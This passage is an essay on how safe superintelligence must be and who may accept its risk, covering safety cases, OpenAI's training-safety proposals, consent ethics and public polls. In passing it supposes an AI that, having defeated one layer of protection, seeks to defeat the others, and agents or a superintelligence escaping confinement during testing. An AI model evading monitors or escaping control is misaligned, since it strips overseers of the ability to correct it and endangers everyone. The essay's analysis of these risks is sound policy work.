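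One can turn a proof into a probability by conservatively assuming that the system fails whenever the real world violates the world model. If the chance of a violation is one in 10,000 per year, even a perfect proof supports a claim of only one in 10,000 per year. Supporting one in 100 million would take evidence that the assumptions fail no more than once in 100 million years, which brings back the problem with testing. Machine-checked proofs can nearly eliminate errors of calculation but leave the other two kinds of error in place. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property of software turned out to be false, so the reliability of proofs was unknown.

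### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

Safety engineers combine tests, calculations and proofs in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. For a case to be useful, engineers have to specify exactly what it is meant to establish, because, as *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) points out, no system is dependable in every respect. The claim can be numerical, such as at most one large radioactive release in two million years, or qualitative.

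On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally, it said, this documentation should amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

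The proposed evidence is mostly about precautions. According to guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, attack their own test environments to find gaps, and keep records that agents cannot alter. They should also have a monitoring system that can pause a run automatically, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds for halting work. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how companies or the public later use a model.

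Neither OpenAI's statement of its aim nor the newspaper's account gives a probability of harm that a safety case would have to establish. Without that number, two assessors could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to continue. Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but wrote that implementing it fully would put developers "miles ahead" of present practice (Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

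OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company had introduced safety cases by November. It describes four layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm or raise the alarm. If each layer failed independently once in 100 attempts, all four would fail together once in 100 million, like the four pumps. But unlike a broken pump, an AI system that had defeated one layer might look for ways to defeat the others. If it had an even chance of defeating each of the rest, all four would fail about once in 800 attempts. The layers would still be worth having, since one layer alone would fail eight times as often.

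### Whether to wait for proof or drop the number

Russell concludes that developers should not build such systems until they can show that the risk is below the limit. OpenAI accepts a similar rule for one kind of research. In a statement quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it says that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human involvement, "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI does not give a numerical definition of "safely" in the statement.

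At one in 100 million, Russell's rule would amount to a ban for the foreseeable future. Testing would take hundreds of millions of years, and even an excellent safety argument would probably leave a risk closer to one in a million. Supporters of the limit should therefore be ready to defend a long ban, including the loss of whatever benefits superintelligence might bring in the meantime. They can reply that a strict requirement would give developers a reason to build simple systems that others can check.

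The opposite conclusion is that a limit no one can verify is the wrong tool. Ladkin (2005) says that when claims of ultra-low software failure rates can't be demonstrated, it is best "simply to give them up". Littlewood and Strigini describe respected engineers who oppose using probabilities for design faults at all, because demanding impossible numbers wastes effort and tempts people to deceive themselves. A company that had to produce a figure of one in 100 million could probably find assumptions that gave it.

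Dropping the number has a drawback too, because good practice doesn't guarantee a safe system. Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices reduce failures. They think one benefit of using probabilities is that a calculation can show when the grounds for confidence are weak, which people deserve to know. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that rough and disputed probabilities are often the only ones available, and that people still have to use them when doing nothing is one of the choices.

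Even if no developer can ever pass a strict limit, the limit is still useful, because it is much easier to show that a developer fails it than that one meets it. Suppose a company claims that its agents will escape confinement at most once in a million years of operation, and one escapes within the first 1,000 years. If the claim were true, the chance of an escape that early would be only about one in 1,000. Regulators could reject the company's safety case after that single escape, before anything worse happened. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI drew a similar lesson and said that developers should not rely on confinement alone.

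The case for refusing permission is stronger for superintelligence than for new aircraft software, because nobody would be left to learn from a mistake. This justifies demanding the best available evidence before anyone builds the system, but it doesn't show that the limit should be one in 100 million.

A good argument could show that AI met a looser limit, though testing alone could not. Suppose an argument had a one in 100 chance of being flawed, and the yearly risk was one in 100 if it was flawed. The remaining risk would be one in 10,000 a year, the level above which British regulators call a risk to an individual unacceptable. Two independent arguments of the same quality would lower it to one in a million. With eight billion people, those risks would still mean 800,000 and 8,000 expected deaths a year, respectively.

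Littlewood and Strigini list the same options for any software that must be safer than the available evidence can show. People can use it with limited confidence, decide not to use it, or openly set a weaker requirement. They regard setting a weaker requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by overstating their evidence.

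## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf

If nobody can show that an AI system meets a strict limit, someone still has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The companies that build AI now make that decision for everyone, and Russell complains that they have never asked permission.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. He asks you and your two closest relatives whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was deciding whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5. The model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, and nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk. Altman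 had also asked few or none of the people he might endanger, whereas the driver asked his passengers. OpenAI released GPT-5 and no catastrophe followed, but that doesn't make the gamble acceptable, just as a successful jump would not have justified the driver's.

### From informed consent to a majority

In medicine, informed consent means that patients learn the risks of a treatment and can refuse it. Häggström finds this hard to extend to a technology that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, a single refusal would stop its development, and the same rule would have stopped much of the technology that made societies rich. If only some people decide, others bear the risk without having agreed to it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, thinks it would be wrong to call this informed consent, because those people cannot opt out.

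Häggström therefore asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent". He thinks this would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. He wants such consent even for a launch that goes well, because the launch would still transform work and society. In his 2026 essay criticising Bostrom, he calls the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population" a reasonable minimum. He still describes this as informed consent, although by Hansson's definition it is a vote.

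An open letter from October 2025 also treats safety and consent as separate conditions. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the technology is reliably safe and controllable and has "strong public buy-in", according to *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* (Nolan, 2025).

A solid majority is a demanding condition. About 30% of the world's people are under 18. If "solid" means 60% of the whole population and only adults vote, about 86% of adults would have to agree. If it means 60% of adults, more than two billion adults could face the risk against their will, along with all the children, who would have no vote.

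The voting rule also affects how large a risk a group can approve. Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Suppose five people have Faust parameters of zero, one in a million, 0.1%, 1% and 5%. If approval required three votes, the group could accept a risk of 0.1%. If it required four, the limit would be one in a million, which is a thousand times lower. Unanimity would allow no risk at all.

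Voters would also have to know whether they were approving one launch or many. Häggström warns that if each new model were allowed a 2% risk of causing extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after a few dozen releases.

### Whether withholding a cure is the same kind of imposition

If superintelligence would cure disease and ageing, delay would also let people die who had not agreed to wait. A government would need laws and inspectors to enforce a ban on superintelligence, and it would be using them against people who wanted to take the risk. Requiring unanimous consent cannot settle the matter, because some people would veto the launch and others would veto the ban.

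The two impositions still differ. Suppose a dying man wants to try an experimental drug that endangers hardly anyone else. If a regulator forbids it, he may die as a result. Now suppose doctors can give him the drug only through the hospital's ventilation system, with a 10% chance of killing everyone in the building. Refusing would still take away his chance of a cure, but he has a much weaker claim to it because the treatment would put other people's lives at risk, as launching superintelligence would.

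Bostrom could answer that everyone in the building has a fatal condition, so they are all patients. But this strengthens the case for asking them. If an early launch served nearly everyone's interests, a well-informed majority should be willing to vote for it. Bostrom has said that one can study the trade-offs without settling who should decide, and that in his surgery comparison the patient presumably has the final say.

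People who vote to wait can vote again the following year, but nobody can reverse a launch that goes wrong. Waiting is irreversible only for those who die in the meantime. Their deaths should count, and governments may count them too little. *Risk within reason*, a 1990 article by the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi, argues that society often gives too much weight to the risks of acting compared with the risks of not acting.

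In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker objects instead that people endanger others all the time, for example by driving to work or passing on infections when they talk. He concludes that risking other people's deaths cannot by itself settle the argument.

He is right that nobody can ask permission for every risk. Häggström agrees that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. But a launch imposes far more risk than one person's driving. Road crashes kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, which has about 240 million licensed drivers, or one death a year for every 6,000 drivers. A launch with a one in a million risk of extinction would mean 8,000 expected deaths, as many as 48 million drivers cause in a year. Driving also differs because drivers accept similar risks from one another, under laws that require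 licences and insurance.

Consent therefore matters only above a certain level of risk. Russell's one in 100 million could serve as that level, and developers would need public agreement to exceed it. A strict limit could then still allow a larger risk, provided that the people exposed to it had a say.

### Chauncey Starr's factor of 1,000

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much more risk people tolerate when they choose it. He assumed that accident records reveal which risks a society has come to accept. For each activity, he compared the risk of death with its estimated monetary benefit. Activities that people chose, such as hunting and skiing, were far more dangerous than those he classed as involuntary, such as airline travel and electric power. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes his conclusion that the public accepts voluntary risks "roughly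 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones.

If that ratio held everywhere, someone who would accept a 1% risk of death from a treatment they chose would accept only a one in 100,000 risk imposed by others. That is still 1,000 times Russell's figure, so the lack of consent alone would not justify his limit.

Otway and Cohen found that Starr's data could not support a precise ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks. He had only four points for involuntary risks. One was natural hazards, which had no benefit, so he placed it arbitrarily on the benefit scale. Another was electric power, which he valued at about $1,000 per person a year, although a different method gave about $100. When Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to his data, leaving out natural hazards, the curves for voluntary and involuntary risks crossed. The ratio therefore depended on the size of the benefit, and they called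 any single number speculative.

Starr had also suggested that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with ten times the benefit could be 1,000 times as dangerous. In the new fit for involuntary risks, acceptable risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit, so the same activity could be a million times as dangerous. Extending these curves to superintelligence could produce almost any limit. Otway and Cohen still thought it mattered whether people could control or avoid a risk. British regulators make a much smaller allowance for choice than Starr did, since their upper limit for workers is ten times the one for the public.

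In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to state how risky each should be. The participants generally considered existing risks too high, which undermines Starr's assumption that people accept whatever risks they live with. They saw little connection between an activity's current risk and its benefit, but allowed more risk for more beneficial activities when they set the levels themselves.

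The participants also tolerated more risk from voluntary activities, but voluntary risks tend to be familiar and controllable as well. They were a small group from one civic organisation, so they cannot represent the public. Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein later suggested that people may dislike involuntary risks mostly because such risks are often unfair or could kill many people at once. Both concerns would apply to superintelligence even if a majority agreed to build it, because an accident could kill everyone, including those who had voted against it.

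### How safe people say AI should be

The most direct evidence on AI comes from the University of Queensland's Survey Assessing Risks from AI, which, unusually, asked people to weigh a percentage risk of catastrophe against benefits and delay. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) summarises the 2025 results.

Two American polls asked when developers should be allowed to build very capable systems. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) reports a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI and released the poll alongside the open letter. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI and the dispute about it. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a poll of likely voters from online panels. Roy Morgan (2025) and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and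 don't care* (Jain, 2026) report polls on whether people expect extinction, not how much risk they would accept.

| Source | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noetel | 933 Australians, 2025 | Should AI be at least as safe as commercial aviation? | 94% expect it |
| Noetel | Same | Delay advanced AI by ten years to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% would support it |
| Noetel | Same | Accept a 1% catastrophic risk to solve climate change and live 20 years longer? | Half would not |
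| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | How should developers proceed with superhuman AI? | 64% say never, or only once it is shown to be safe and controllable |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 US likely voters, June 2026 | Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Roy Morgan | 1,413 Australians, October 2025 | Does AI present a risk of human extinction within two decades? | About 25% say yes |
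| Jain | 3,008 US registered voters, May–June 2026 | Is AI likely to cause human extinction? | 27% say yes |

In Bostrom's simplest model, raising life expectancy from 40 years to 60 justifies a risk of up to 33%. Yet half the Australians surveyed refused a 1% risk for the same 20 extra years and a solution to climate change. They may have cared about other people and later generations, or they may not have believed the offer. The result also counts against Häggström's expectation that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% risk in exchange for living to 1,000, since about half the respondents did not rule out that risk for a much smaller gain.

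The 80% support for a ten-year delay also departs from a simple count of lives. Cutting the risk from 5% to 0.5% would raise the chance of success by about 4.7%, but at 170,000 deaths a day, deaths during the wait would equal about 7.5% of the world's population. If superintelligence would end most deaths, the delay would lose more lives than it saved, counting only existing people. Respondents might have answered differently if told this. In an online discussion of an earlier round of the survey, *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, one of the researchers said he did not know whether making the trade-offs more prominent would have changed the answers.

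Many Americans see the benefits and still want to wait. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build superhuman AI. Since 64% wanted developers to prove safety first or never build it, at least 22% held both views.

Bostrom argues that old people have the most to gain from an early launch. Yet in an AI Policy Institute poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Older people may be more concerned because they use AI less, and people can be concerned without wanting a later launch, but the result gives little reason to think older people would vote for an early one.

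### What the answers can support

Apparent support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 66% chose the standards and only 21% chose the ban. Together, these results suggest that most voters want strong safeguards and would accept a ban mainly if the alternative were no regulation.

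The 82% who said companies should hold off until they could demonstrate control were answering an agree-or-disagree question, a format that tends to produce agreement. The question also didn't specify how certain the demonstration had to be, so someone who wanted a 99% chance of control and someone who wanted Russell's limit could both have agreed.

Asking people for probabilities also causes problems. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), people estimated the chance of extinction on a slider that moved in steps of 1%, so the smallest answer above zero, 1%, was a million times as large as one in 100 million. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% but the median was about 15%, and either number could be reported as the public's view.

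Most people have no experience that helps them distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in 100 million. In studies of what people would pay to avoid small risks, they often give nearly the same answer when the risk is several times larger. Comparing a risk to something familiar can help, which is an advantage of the Australian question about aviation. But the comparison is rough, because a passenger's risk is per flight and forecasts of AI catastrophe cover decades.

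Noetel puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight and says expert estimates make AI at least 4,000 times riskier. He does not show how he calculated this. The lowest expert estimate he uses, 2%, comes to about 0.027% a year if spread evenly to 2100. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would be 8,000 times the risk of one flight, but only 800 times the yearly risk of someone who takes ten flights a year. The respondents may also have been picturing chatbots or self-driving cars instead of superintelligence.

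These polls are fairly good evidence that most Australians and Americans would reject a 10% risk of extinction, since half the Australians polled refused a 1% risk even for large benefits. We cannot infer from them whether people would accept a risk of one in 10,000 or insist on one in 100 million. The polls also cover only two rich countries, with less than 5% of the world's population. If Charles Jones is right that poorer people have more reason to accept risk for economic growth, people worldwide might vote to accept more risk.

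### Who could decide in practice

In aviation, nuclear power, food and medicines, government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk after weighing it against the benefits, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. Many people would like something similar for AI. When Bryson Gillette polled people on who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, they most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and the companies developing it came fourth. Noetel reports that only 23% of Australians trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

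Governments already have some of the necessary power. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The experts and superforecasters the institute surveyed gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. But restricting release might come too late for superintelligence, which could escape while its developers were still testing it.

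A national government also has a much stronger claim to forbid a launch than to approve one. If the United States banned superintelligence on its own territory, it might delay benefits for foreigners, but it would not expose them to a new danger. If it approved a launch, it would put the whole world at risk on behalf of about 4% of the people affected. An agreement between the United States and China could stop most of the race, but it could not provide the majority that Häggström wants, because the two countries have only about a fifth of the world's population.

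Governments could agree by treaty that nobody may launch a superintelligence until countries with a set share of the world's population approve. To make the decision better informed, they could also hold citizens' assemblies, where randomly chosen people hear evidence from several sides before they vote. Both would be slow, and neither would protect people from a country or company that refused to take part.

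Ordinary elections are unlikely to settle the question soon. In Jain's poll, 27% of American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all those polled named AI among their two most important issues. A candidate could therefore win while holding almost any view on superintelligence, and the result would be weak evidence of whether voters had accepted the risk.
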